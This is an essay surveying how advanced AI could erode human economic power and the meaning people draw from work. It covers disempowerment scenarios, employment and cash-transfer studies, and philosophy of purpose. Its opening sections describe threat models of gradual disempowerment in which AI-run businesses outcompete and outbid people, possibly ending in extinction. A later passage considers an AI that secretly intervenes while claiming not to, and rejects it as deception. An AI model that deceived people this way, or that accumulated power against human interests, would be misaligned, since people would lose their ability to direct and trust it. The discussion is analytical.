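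A government that relies on income tax has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them healthy. It also needs officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders to act against their own families and neighbours. A company that treats its staff badly may lose them to a competitor. If AI replaces the taxpayers, officials, soldiers and staff, these reasons for treating people well weaken or disappear.

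Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen gradually, without any AI system rebelling. Companies that insist on human decisions lose to faster ones. Students and employers stop investing in skills that AI may soon have, which makes people less useful even before AI can replace them. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws help them replace more people.

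At first, people might live well while their share of wealth and influence shrank. Later, they might be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses could outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction. On this view, as on Grace's, job loss is more dangerous than people fear, because workers would lose much of their power to insist on an income as well as their salaries.

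This is a problem even if every AI system is obedient and competent. A company's AI can serve the company faithfully and a ministry's AI can serve the ministry, while neither organisation has much reason to care about ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that making each AI do what its designers intend is not enough. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

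Drago and Laine compare AI to oil. Some states that earn their money from natural resources neglect their people, because spending on schools and hospitals does not increase that income. Drago and Laine expect AI to create the same incentive, which they call the intelligence curse. One sign would be a change in where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average developed country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

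They also argue that technology has previously changed who holds power. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so small groups of warriors could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large parts of the population, and rulers came to depend on mass armies. Power then spread more widely and inequality fell. AI could reverse this if a few people could run an army and an economy without anyone else's help.

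### Votes, property and Norway's oil

The most obvious objection is that people could still vote. Pensioners do no paid work, yet many democracies spend more on them than on any other group that receives benefits. If most voters lost their jobs, they could elect a government that taxed the owners of AI.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while their results mattered less. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean, and citizens might no longer understand the decisions well enough to challenge them. The example of pensioners is also limited, because they live among working relatives who expect to grow old themselves. Even so, voters would not lose their power immediately. While AI was replacing workers but governments still needed people, voters could create shared funds and legal rights that would be hard to abolish later.

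Property might protect people too. Someone who owns land or shares does not need an employer's goodwill, and basic capital would extend this protection to everyone. But owners depend on courts and police to enforce their rights, and governments have seized property many times. Growiec and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems respect human property but accumulate their own much faster, so the human share of the economy shrinks towards zero. People could still remain comfortable as long as the AI systems kept respecting their property.

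Norway is the best counterexample to the resource curse. It has put its oil money into a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its citizens are among the richest and happiest in the world. Drago and Laine accept that good government can break the curse, and cite research showing that countries already fairly democratic when they found oil mostly avoided harm to their democracies, but they reply that few countries are as well run as Norway. Norway's government also gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil, so it still needs its people's work. Its example therefore can't show how a democracy would behave if it didn't need that work.

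Oman and Equatorial Guinea show that a state's source of income does not settle how it treats its people. Both were very poor autocracies in the 1970s and later earned about $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. According to research that Drago and Laine quote, rulers tend to share the money when they fear a revolt. They would have less reason to fear one if AI could watch the whole population and operate the weapons.

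*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions a different part of the argument, the assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their power. Advanced chips depend on long supply chains, stable governments and customers with money. Mass poverty or unrest could disrupt chip production before AI was able to run it alone. The disruption would be painful, but it might give people a chance to change course.

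AI might replace some of the protection that people lost. Human soldiers limit a government's power because they can refuse to shoot protesters, and an AI that cared about citizens could refuse too. It could also refuse to rig an election or help officials hide their actions. Unlike an AI that overruled companies to save jobs, it would only be refusing to do harm itself. But governments that want obedience would choose a different AI, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that states may prefer machines to officials partly because machines lack personal convictions. The protection would therefore depend on who chose the AI's values and whether citizens still had the power to influence that choice.

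### What AI developers say they should do

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers that have published most about job loss, accept some responsibility for it. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) noted that people were increasingly giving the company's AI whole tasks instead of working through them with it, and listed policies that the company thought deserved further study. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (June 2026) is more definite. It states that the company is "not seeking job displacement" and is working "to prevent or minimize it", and describes the main challenge as sharing the gains from AI widely.

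Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes different measures for different levels of unemployment. At 10%, it would prioritise more generous unemployment insurance, with extra help for basic needs and the worst-affected industries. If AI became a general substitute for human labour, governments could also reward companies for replacing workers gradually, much as Lehr and Restrepo's tax would discourage companies from replacing them too fast. At unprecedented levels, the company suggests basic income, public investment funds or shared ownership, but says it is less sure of the right answers.

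Amodei has said that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a basic income, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic committed $200 million to research and trials of promising policies. That could fund useful studies, but it amounts to less than a dollar per American adult. Anthropic's research institute plans to talk to workers who face displacement, and the company says the institute's findings will influence how it acts.

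OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers ideas "to keep people first" and calls them "early and exploratory". They include a public wealth fund and social safety nets that respond quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The Decoder reports that OpenAI also proposes trials of a four-day week at full pay and higher taxes on the capital gains of top earners. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was considering who should receive research grants.

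Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* recommends some suspicion, because companies may propose whatever suits them, but takes the ideas seriously because governments have produced little as ambitious. A company can support a tax in public and lobby against it once a parliament takes it up. It can also change its voluntary promises. Drago and Laine point out that OpenAI originally limited its investors' profits so that the world would share in the rest if AGI came to dominate the economy. By April 2025, it was already restructuring to remove the limit.

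Most of the measures both companies suggest need governments to pass laws. This partly shifts responsibility to governments, but a developer acting alone would achieve little, since employers could buy similar AI from a rival. A law that taxed every developer's profits would not put either company at a disadvantage, and people could rely on the money even if the companies changed their minds.

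## How much of the meaning in people's lives depends on paid work?

People without jobs might miss something that a guaranteed income does not replace. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a policy brief by Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, argues that regular cash payments give people autonomy and safety, but do not by themselves provide meaning, social inclusion, status or a structured day. This idea goes back to a study of an Austrian village in 1931. Most later researchers measured mental health or life satisfaction, and few asked directly about purpose. Their results are therefore better evidence about whether joblessness makes people unhappy than about whether it makes life seem pointless.

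### A village without work

Marienthal, near Vienna, had 1,486 inhabitants and depended on one factory. Migrant Knowledge (2020) describes a lively community before the Depression, with workers' clubs, a library and left-wing newspapers that people read eagerly. The factory had shut by 1930, and three-quarters of the families came to depend on unemployment insurance. Austrian socialists disagreed about whether long-term unemployment made people apathetic or revolutionary. Marcus writes in *Austria* that the party leader Otto Bauer suggested studying the town to settle the question.

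Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel spent three months collecting material and found the villagers resigned. Their book, *Marienthal*, argues that people who are out of work for a long time stop using even the few opportunities they have left. Villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before the closure, although they had far more time to read.

Marie Jahoda later argued that, besides providing pay, a job structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a recognised place in society and keeps them active. She called these the latent benefits of work because employers provide them without meaning to.

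Marienthal alone cannot show that losing these benefits caused the apathy, because the families also became poor and the researchers had no similar village with a working factory for comparison. Clavey (2019) adds in *Resiliency or Resignation* that later readers have largely overlooked the study's political origins.

### Guaranteed jobs in the same place

Ninety years later, the Austrian employment service tested a job guarantee in the municipality that includes Marienthal. The program ran from October 2020 to March 2024 and covered every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months. The jobs included childcare, gardening, carpentry and helping elderly neighbours. Nobody refused an offer, although participants could have done so without losing their benefits.

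In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose one person from each pair to start four months before the other. In February 2021 they compared 21 people from the early group with 22 who were still waiting. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combined Jahoda's five benefits with freedom from money worries, the early group averaged 0.68 and the others 0.57. Some of the early group were not yet working, so Kasy and Lehner estimate that the effect of having a job was about twice this difference.

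Money worries eased the most, unsurprisingly, since average income was about €1,280 a month in the early group and €890 in the other. People also felt more recognised and probably more active. The gains in social contact, shared purpose and time structure were too small to distinguish from chance in such a small group, and anxiety and depression barely changed. In their policy brief, Kasy and Lehner credit the programme with large improvements in all five latent benefits, which is more than this comparison supports.

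The people still waiting for their jobs already reported higher well-being and felt more included than unemployed people in nearby towns without a guarantee. They had only just started their training, so little of this difference can have come from having more to do each day. The prospect of secure work, or of no longer counting as unemployed, may have been enough to improve how they felt. The comparison was not randomised, and fewer people answered the survey in the other towns.

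### Work compared with the same amount of cash

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of work from the effect of pay by giving some people the money without the job. They studied 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who have no legal right to work there, and randomly assigned small blocks of the camps to a work, cash or control group. Workers earned about $5.30 a week for eight weeks. The cash group received the same amount for answering a short weekly survey, and the control group received $0.60 for answering it.

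The job was to walk around the block four times a day and record what 15 neighbours were doing. The researchers explained that the information would help aid organisations provide better services. Work raised an index of psychological and social well-being by 0.21 units compared with the control group, while cash raised it by 0.06, an increase that could have been due to chance.

Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to a position better than about 59% of it. The improvement was nearly as large as the difference in depression before the experiment between refugees who had lost someone close to them in the violence in Myanmar and those who had not. When the eight weeks ended, more than half of the workers chose to work another week without pay, although they could instead have earned about $2.50, roughly the average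 participant's savings, for answering a brief survey.

Hussam and colleagues then tested which parts of the job helped, and found little support for several of the benefits on Jahoda's list. Giving workers a calendar of their working days made no difference to their well-being. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than the cash group, and the extra conversations took place on days off. People who had been idle longer each day did not gain more from having a job. Boredom and loneliness therefore do not seem to explain most of the effect, though these tests do not rule out a benefit from structure, since every worker had some kind of schedule.

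The clearest change was in how valuable people thought they were to their families. Work raised this for both men and women, while cash raised it for women but lowered it for men. Of all the measures in these studies, this comes closest to a sense of being needed, but it may also depend on custom. In a community that expects men to earn a living, a man without a job may feel worthless to his family even if they have enough to eat.

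### How much work, and does it have to be useful?

The refugees worked about seven and a half hours a week, less than one ordinary working day. If so little work had the same effect elsewhere, five people could share one full-time job and all might benefit. That would make it much easier to spread the remaining work as machines took over more tasks. But Hussam and colleagues did not compare shorter and longer hours, so their study does not show how much work is enough. People in the camps also had very little else to do, so someone with hobbies, a car and a circle of friends might gain less from a few hours of paid work.

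The experiment did show that doing the work mattered, not only having a job. Workers' well-being was about 0.1 standard deviations lower for each extra day since they had last worked. A government that gave people job titles and salaries but no work might therefore not help them much.

Most people seem to find meaning even in jobs that outsiders look down on. Hussam and colleagues cite research by Soffia, Wood and Burchell, who found that 94% of workers in occupations sociologists have considered useless or alienating regarded their own work as meaningful. They also cite a survey of employed Indians with little schooling, 59% of whom thought their work helped society. These workers may have been right, or they may have needed to believe in their work. Neither result shows how people would feel about work they knew to be unnecessary, and the refugees had good reason to think theirs was of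 some use.

### Money without a job

The cash payments in the camps were small and lasted two months, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a permanent income. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial in Germany that paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years, with no conditions except answering surveys, and compared them with 1,580 people who did not receive the payments. All participants were between 21 and 40, lived alone at the start and had below-average incomes.

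Recipients' mental health improved by 0.31 standard deviations, life satisfaction by 0.43 and purpose in life by 0.25. They spent 1.3 hours more a week with friends, slept longer, felt more in control of their lives and gave away 7% to 8% of the money. Eighteen months after the payments stopped, almost all of the overall improvement remained even though satisfaction with income had faded, which suggests that people had used the money to make lasting changes in their lives.

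This is the most direct evidence that something other than a job can increase people's sense of purpose, but it is weaker than the evidence for the other outcomes. About half of the 0.25 came from a decline among the people who received no payments, and the effect was only weakly significant without an adjustment for differences between the groups at the start. More importantly, recipients had the money on top of their jobs. More than nine in ten were working when the trial began, and *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on whether people were employed. Bohmann and colleagues think staying in work probably contributed to the improvement.

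A larger American trial was less encouraging. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenResearch, a nonprofit backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the effects faded in the second and third, according to a passage of the nonprofit's report quoted by Futurism.

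Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the American payments had less effect than the German ones because American recipients shared the money with their households, which averaged three people, and because Germany has nearly universal health insurance. That is plausible, but the American trial paid almost ten times as many people, so its estimates should be more precise. According to Bohmann and colleagues, the American results rule out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the German effect.

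The economists Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini studied how Swedish lottery winners felt in the long run. *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a summary from SOFI, a research institute at Stockholm University, reports that winners became more satisfied with their lives but not necessarily happier. Bohmann and colleagues report that their mental health did not improve. One of the mental health questions was about feeling important, so a large sum of money does not seem to have made people feel that they mattered more.

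Money can therefore make people more satisfied with life, and sometimes healthier, without replacing what they get from work. These trials did not test whether money could replace that, because they did not take anyone's job away.

### When the unemployed retire

Retirement offers a way to test whether unemployed people suffer from the lack of work itself. When they retire, their days stay much the same and their income usually changes little, but nobody expects them to have a job any more. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, followed people in a large German survey between 1984 and 2009, comparing 696 who had been unemployed for at least two years before retiring with 2,115 who had been working.

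| Before retirement | Satisfaction in the last year before retiring (0–10) | Satisfaction in the first year of retirement (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Long-term unemployed | 6.1 | 6.5 |

The unemployed became more satisfied when they retired, even though they gained none of the benefits on Jahoda's list except perhaps a respectable place in society. Retirement closed about a third of the gap in satisfaction between the two groups. Much of the rest may reflect lasting differences, since the unemployed group also had lower incomes, less education and poorer health.

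Hetschko and colleagues attribute the gain in happiness when unemployed people retire to a change in the standards they use to judge their lives. Society expects people of working age to have a job, but doesn't expect this of pensioners. In VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, they say the loss of identity from falling short of this expectation seems to account for most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment. In a presentation of the results, they said more cautiously that it explains the harm "at least to some extent".

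The cautious version is easier to defend, because people who retire also no longer have to apply for jobs, and they receive a secure pension instead of an uncertain benefit. People who had been looking for work shortly before they retired seem to have gained more than those who had not, though that estimate is imprecise. Hetschko and colleagues adjusted for job searches and income, but it is harder to adjust for the relief of no longer worrying about the future.

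The results also differ between men and women. Men who retired from long-term unemployment gained about 0.4 points more than men who retired from a job. Women with no earlier spell of unemployment showed almost no such difference. Hetschko and colleagues argue that this supports their explanation because society expects men, more than women, to do paid work. The refugee men who felt less valuable to their families when they received cash without work fit the same pattern.

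In one study, people who retired from a job were on average as satisfied as before, even though they had given up a daily routine, colleagues and a shared purpose. Within that average, 31% became more satisfied and 31% became less satisfied. The study covers only people who did not intend to work again, so it leaves out many who felt forced to stop. Even so, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that everybody needs a job to live well.

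### Would joblessness hurt if nobody worked?

One explanation for this evidence is Jahoda's, that work meets basic needs. If so, people without jobs would suffer even if nobody else had one. The other is that people suffer because they fall short of a standard that others meet, in which case the harm would shrink if the standard disappeared.

Several studies that Hetschko and colleagues summarise support the second account. In Britain, Clark found that the gap in well-being between people with and without jobs was smaller in regions with more unemployment, and others found the same in Australia, South Africa and Germany. Stutzer and Lalive judged the strength of the local work ethic by votes on cutting unemployment benefits, and found that the gap was smaller where the ethic was weaker. But high unemployment could also narrow the gap by making people with jobs afraid of losing them, in which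 case the unemployed would be no better off.

Knabe and colleagues found that long-term unemployed people were much less satisfied with their lives than employed people, but felt about as good over the course of a day. They were sadder during similar activities, but spent more of their time on enjoyable ones. These results fit better with unemployed people judging that they have failed to live as they should than with empty days being the main problem, because empty days should have made them feel worse during the day.

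Marienthal is the main evidence on the other side. Most families there were out of work, so few people had working neighbours to envy, but they still became apathetic. The refugees also lived among many others without regular work. Only 11% of those in the experiment had worked in the previous month. This understates how common work was in the camps, because Hussam and colleagues recruited only people who had not worked in the past two weeks.

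Both cases are consistent with the second account, since expectations about work can outlast the jobs that created them. Marienthal's workers had lost their jobs only a year or two earlier, and the refugees came from communities where men were expected to earn. Both groups were also poor and had little control over their future. Hardship and lost standing could explain much of what happened to them.

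Both accounts may be partly right. The expectation that people should work probably explains much of the harm of unemployment, especially for men, because retirement relieves that harm without providing any work. But people may still need company, activity and a sense of usefulness when they are no longer expected to work. Many pensioners meet these needs through family, friends and voluntary work, which a 30-year-old who has just lost a job may find harder to do.

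If losing a job hurts mainly because people expect a successful life to include work, the worst time would be early in a wave of automation, when only a minority had lost their jobs. A slow transition could keep unemployed people in that minority for decades. A fast one would make unemployment common sooner, but people's idea of a successful life might take a generation to change. If losing a job hurts mainly because work meets people's needs, the harm would grow with the number of people out of work, unless clubs, schools or voluntary organisations expanded quickly enough to replace what employers had provided.

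All of these studies took place in a world that still needed human work. The people of Marienthal could hope that the factory would reopen. German pensioners could look back on jobs in which they had been needed, and younger people's work paid for their pensions. Lottery winners and people with a basic income could still take a job in which they would be useful. The studies therefore cannot show how people would live if nobody's work were needed.

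## Could AI give people a purpose once it does everything better?

Nobody has lived in a world with no use for human work, so philosophers and novelists have had to imagine one. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people have built superintelligence safely and used it well, and that human effort no longer serves any practical purpose. He calls this condition "post-instrumental" and asks what people would live for in it.

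### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines do paid work better and more cheaply than people. People would have no jobs, but they would still have to exercise to stay fit, study to learn a language and bring up their own children. Chace, in a review of Bostrom's book, mentions that people might keep jobs in which customers want a conscious being, though only until machines became conscious too.

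In deep redundancy, even that effort is unnecessary. Hammerton (2024), in another review of *Deep Utopia*, gives two of Bostrom's examples. Tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept, and AI could edit their brains to add a new skill without any study. Whatever people wanted to achieve, it would be easier to ask an AI for it.

Exercise is the easier of these cases to accept. Suppose a woman runs three mornings a week, partly for her heart and partly because she enjoys it. The robots remove only the first reason, so she can keep running, while people who hate running can stop. Learning is more troubling. A man who spends two years studying Italian to read Dante may be proud of having managed it. If he could learn Italian just as well overnight, the two years would seem unnecessary, and he might never start.

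Parenting is the hardest case. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* describes Bostrom's example of an AI nanny that responds to a child better than any parent could, and even has the right flaws. A mother who insisted on raising the child herself would then always be doing some harm. That may be true of feeding, teaching and calming a child, but it is much less convincing when a girl wants her own father at the school play, because a more skilled visitor could not replace him. Chace reports another concern, that parenting would fill too little of a very long life to give it a purpose.

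In all three cases, people act partly for a result and partly for the sake of the activity, and AI makes only the first reason obsolete. But needing the result may be what keeps people going. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's outer skeleton, which gives shape to the soft parts inside. He wonders whether people without such necessities would still have structure in their lives or turn into "contented pleasure blobs".

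### Why a well-meaning AI might be unable to help

An AI that cared about people would presumably want to help with this problem too. The argument that it could not do so has four premises:

1. A person is needed only if something of value would be lost if they stopped contributing.
2. An AI that is able and willing to supply the same thing prevents the loss.
3. If the AI holds back to keep people needed, the need exists only because the AI chose to hold back.
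4. A need that exists only for that reason does not give people a real purpose.

If all four are true, an AI cannot do everything it can for people and also leave them needed. In a village where AI can cure every illness, the doctor would have nothing to do. The AI could leave broken arms to her, but she would know that her patients were waiting longer and healing worse to give her a sense of purpose.

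Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Amputation of Destiny*, an essay about the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction. Its citizens live for about four hundred years in perfect health, while superintelligent machines called Minds run everything. The one desire the Culture cannot satisfy at home is "the urge not to feel useless", so it sends people to help less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky objects that the Minds could do this too, and do it faster and better. The Minds don't need the humans, he writes, "and yet the humans need to be needed". He thinks it would not help to give people "cute little roles that any Mind could do better in a flash".

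Restrepo reaches the same worry through economics. He writes that work gave people "the sense that they would be missed", and that AGI would break this connection. But people in his model never become completely useless. If everyone in the economy of designers and repairers stopped working, output would still fall, although the fraction lost would shrink as compute grew.

The small size of that loss does not fully explain why people would feel unneeded, because one nurse today also adds almost nothing to national output. But her patients would notice her absence. In Restrepo's economy, machines would take over an absent repairer's work, so no particular person would go without a repair, and output would fall slightly somewhere else.

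The argument has a limit in Restrepo's model, where compute is scarce. An AI might leave repairs to people because the compute would do more good elsewhere, rather than for the repairers' sake, so their work would be a real help. The argument applies fully only once an AI can take on one task without neglecting another. Until then, Restrepo thinks hospitality, live performance and similar work could remain meaningful.

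### Games and chosen obstacles

People already pursue many goals that nobody needs them to reach. *The Grasshopper* (Suits, 2014), a philosophical dialogue first published in 1978, defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers want the ball in the hole, but they accept rules that forbid the quickest ways of getting it there because there would be no golf without those rules. The Marginalian (2026) quotes Suits's remark that adding needless obstacles would be irrational in any other activity but is essential to a game.

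A better method therefore does not make a game pointless. A mountain climber would refuse a helicopter ride to the top (New Statesman, 2019). An AI that could place the ball in the hole or carry the climber up would threaten these games no more than the helicopter does. Suits concluded that playing games is central to the ideal human life. Bostrom calls the goals people set themselves in this way "artificial purpose" and expects AI to design absorbing challenges for people.

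On the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Danaher explains that a life of games lacks something because, although games can be fun, nothing of value depends on whether a player wins. Games are evidence that people can have goals, effort and satisfaction without being needed, so people who are no longer needed may not lose all of these too, but games are weaker evidence that anyone would still be needed.

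Team games come closer. If a goalkeeper doesn't turn up, the match is spoilt for everyone else, and a robot in goal would not fix that as long as the players wanted to play with people. The need for a goalkeeper would also come from the players rather than from an AI. The stakes are small, but people who play in a team every week may care a great deal about the game.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander doubts that sport would remain exciting if science could predict its results. He imagines a computer that uses people's genes and training to predict exactly how much weight they will be able to lift. The few with the best genes would compete to follow the ideal programme most faithfully, and one would lose because he missed a session to attend his mother's funeral. If people could redesign their bodies, competitions might become arguments about which designs were fair. These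 changes would damage championships more than a tennis match between two friends, who already know they will never win Wimbledon.

Yudkowsky argues in *31 Laws of Fun* that an easy way around a challenge can make the challenge feel less real, even to people who refuse to use it. He also thinks that one excellent video game after another would not add up to a life story, because each would end without lasting consequences. The first claim is doubtful as a general rule, since people kept playing chess after computers became better at it. The second is harder to answer because today's chess players also have jobs, families and debts, so nobody knows whether games could provide most of the purpose in a person's life.

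Danaher (2019) is more hopeful in *Automation and Utopia*, arguing that the end of work could be good for people because it would free them from miserable jobs and give them more time for creativity and exploration. One future he describes is a "virtual utopia", in which people stop competing with machines for practical importance and devote themselves to games and other activities whose stakes they have chosen. On this view, AI cannot keep people needed, but they can live well without being needed.

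### When it matters who acts

The second premise assumes that an AI can supply whatever a person supplies, but sometimes part of the value lies in who acts, as with a friend's visit to the hospital or a promise. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, gives the example of a wedding speech. An AI might write a better one, but the couple might be disappointed that their friend had put no thought into it. The Independent mentions another of Bostrom's examples, a handmade gift meant to express the maker's feelings for the recipient.

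Traditions can also require people to act for themselves. Bostrom points out that robots performing a community's rituals would not be carrying on its tradition. Alexander adds that nobody can send a robot to fast for them on Yom Kippur, and that if a grandmother hoped her descendants would remember her, only they can fulfill that hope. But he doubts that religion would survive unchanged if superintelligence could establish which faith, if any, was true, and he suggests that worship might then feel like an administrative duty, such as filing a tax return.

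These examples weaken the argument considerably, because the AI in them cannot provide what the couple or the grandmother wants, so it isn't holding back. The examples also meet the requirement that Danaher's games do not, since another person benefits if the speaker or the grandchild makes the effort.

Bostrom's "gift of purpose" extends the idea. Suppose Anna cares about Ben and wants him to have what he wants, and Ben wants Anna to do something herself. Only Anna can satisfy that wish, so she has a purpose. A friend could also give her a purpose deliberately by adopting a wish that depends on her effort.

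Alexander finds this "a little gimmicky" and shows why with a more extreme version. Ben pledges to be sad unless Anna climbs Everest, so she has to climb it to end his sadness. He agrees to this because he will also be making a difference by giving her a purpose. If Ben could stop being sad whenever he liked, Anna would be solving a problem that he maintains for her benefit. The doctor left with broken arms would be in the same position. The gift seems more genuine if Ben has always loved mountains and would want Anna to see the summit even if she had plenty of other things to do.

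Particular people are also needed only as long as others continue to want them. Greenberg has a friend who still prefers to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, but she doesn't feel this way about all her friends. Bostrom thinks AI companions could become better at friendship than humans, just as some people are already better at it than others. If everyone came to prefer AI companions, visits and speeches from human friends would stop being valuable in this way, and people would lose another way of being needed.

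Greenberg says it would matter to him whether a companion was conscious, but Bostrom suspects that many people would forget to ask. Future companions might be conscious anyway. In *Friendship Is Optimal*, a novella that the essay *varieties of doom* discusses, a superintelligence creates friends for each person who are as morally important as that person but exist only to play parts in their life. A lonely person would have company, but the AI would have created other people to cure their loneliness. *31 Laws of Fun* recommends against artificially perfect partners because dealing with other people is one of the most complicated and interesting things anyone does.

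These purposes may also fill only a small part of a life, since most people give few wedding speeches. Bostrom expects people to care more about "quiet values", such as honouring ancestors or shaping their lives beautifully, once they no longer have to worry about disease and poverty. He compares these values to stars, which are in the sky all day but become visible only after sunset. This is plausible for people who already feel drawn to such things, but it is hard to know whether everyone else would come to feel the same way.

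### Help that leaves room for effort

How an AI helps people could also affect how much their own efforts matter. Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* imagines an AI whose goal is for a man to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750, so it gives him $250. He appears to have earned 99.975% of the money himself, but the AI would have given him the whole million if it had predicted that he would do nothing. A second AI gives him $1,000,000 regardless of what he earns, so anything he earns adds to his total.

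| | He works | He does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AI that makes up the difference to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| AI that gives $1,000,000 regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

The second AI gives him much more money, but his work makes a difference of $999,750, whereas with the first AI it makes none. A basic income works like the second AI, and a benefit that tops everyone up to a fixed level works like the first. A very generous gift may still weaken people's motivation. Yudkowsky observes that some children with enormous trust funds never become capable adults, even though nothing prevents them from trying.

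Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could improve the rules of the world and then leave people to work within them. The rules would have to be stable and simple enough to understand, like gravity. Gravity acts on every aeroplane, so engineers learn how it works and design for it. He offers this as a minimum that any better plan should match.

An AI might instead promise not to intervene and then secretly rescue people when things went badly. People would keep trying because they believed they could fail. Yudkowsky rejects this because people can want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do, and an AI that respected this wish could not satisfy it by deceiving them.

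Fixed rules also cast doubt on the fourth premise, that a need does not give real purpose if it exists only because an AI held back. When parents choose to have a baby, the baby's need for them exists because of their choice, but nobody would call it fake. Once the baby is born, the parents cannot end that need by changing their minds. The doctor's patients are different because the AI could heal them at any moment. If the AI had bound itself never to intervene, the patients would need the doctor as much as the baby needs its parents.

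An AI could therefore keep people needed, but only by letting things go wrong when people failed. It might reasonably let them burn their own dinners, but it could hardly let children die to give doctors important work. The more serious the purpose, the more harm the AI would have to allow. An AI that cared about people would therefore probably leave them needed mainly for things of modest importance.

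People might accept greater risks for themselves. Alexander likes a suggestion in Bostrom's book that a utopia could include zones where no AI would rescue anyone. Climbers there would face real danger and depend on each other. But he asks what should happen if a climber falls into a crevasse, regrets entering the zone and calls for help. Always rescuing climbers would remove the danger, but never rescuing them would let people die because of a choice they no longer endorsed. Alexander thinks politics might also remain meaningful, because people would still have to settle questions like this one.

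### Making people more capable

The argument depends on AI being more capable than people. Danaher's other possible future, the "cyborg utopia", would challenge this by combining people with technology. According to Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, the aim is to keep people economically valuable and preserve their role as the most intelligent species. Danaher doubts that this future would be as attractive as it first sounds. The technology might be dangerous or arrive too late, and people who relied on it might become less capable elsewhere in their lives.

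Yudkowsky prefers that people grow more intelligent gradually, over centuries, and they might eventually become as capable as the Minds. Until then, he would keep superintelligences out of people's daily lives. One reader of *Amputation of Destiny* replied that some people would want to grow as fast as possible, and whoever reached the level of the Minds first could make everyone else superfluous. Preventing that would mean limiting how intelligent people could become.

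Greater ability would not guarantee that anyone was needed either. If a billion people could each do whatever an AI can do, any one of them could stop and the others would cope. They would be in a better position than people whom AI had left far behind, because together they would still be doing the world's work. But if they all stopped, the AI could take over, so whether people as a group were needed would again depend on whether the AI was willing to take over.

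### Feeling needed and being needed

AI could more easily change how people feel. Alexander notes that drugs and mystical experiences already give some people a powerful sense of meaning, and that a superintelligence could surely produce one on demand. Chace describes Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has altered his mind to delight in carving chair legs. Peer carves hundreds of thousands of them without ever getting bored, though his life looks boring to an observer.

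Many people would regard such feelings as cheating. Alexander reads much of Bostrom's book as a search for ways to satisfy people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. People who object only to artificial bliss could appreciate art. Those who want excitement and a chance of failure could take up sport, and those who want to help others could give each other purposes. Rituals might satisfy people who reject purposes others invented for them. Alexander doubts that anything would be left for people who insist on making a unique and interesting difference to many lives.

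The charge of cheating is stronger for some feelings than for others. If an AI made tea taste wonderful, the person drinking it would not have to believe anything false. But if an AI made a man feel that his family depended on him when it did not, he would be mistaken about his own life, and if he found out, he might be more upset than before.

An AI could avoid deceiving him by removing his wish to be needed, so that he would know nobody depended on him and would not mind. *31 Laws of Fun* accepts this as one possible solution, but recommends changing people's surroundings before altering their minds, and making small changes before large ones. It would also matter whether he had asked for the change, because removing the wish without his consent would do more to solve the AI's problem than his own.

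Meaning may not require being needed. Hammerton discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be directed towards what is good in a way that produces something of value. Lives in Bostrom's utopia would not meet this standard if human effort achieved nothing. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have better opportunities to do so than they have now. He proposes a theory of meaning that allows for this, but Hammerton points out that Bostrom does not systematically defend it against its rivals, or show how much beauty and pleasure would make up for a life with less meaning.

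Bostrom's reply seems right about some lives. A monk who spends his days in contemplation may have a meaningful life even if he produces nothing. The reply would be less comforting to someone who became a nurse to relieve suffering. She could be glad that nobody was suffering any more and still feel that the most important part of her life was over.

### Would anything important be lost?

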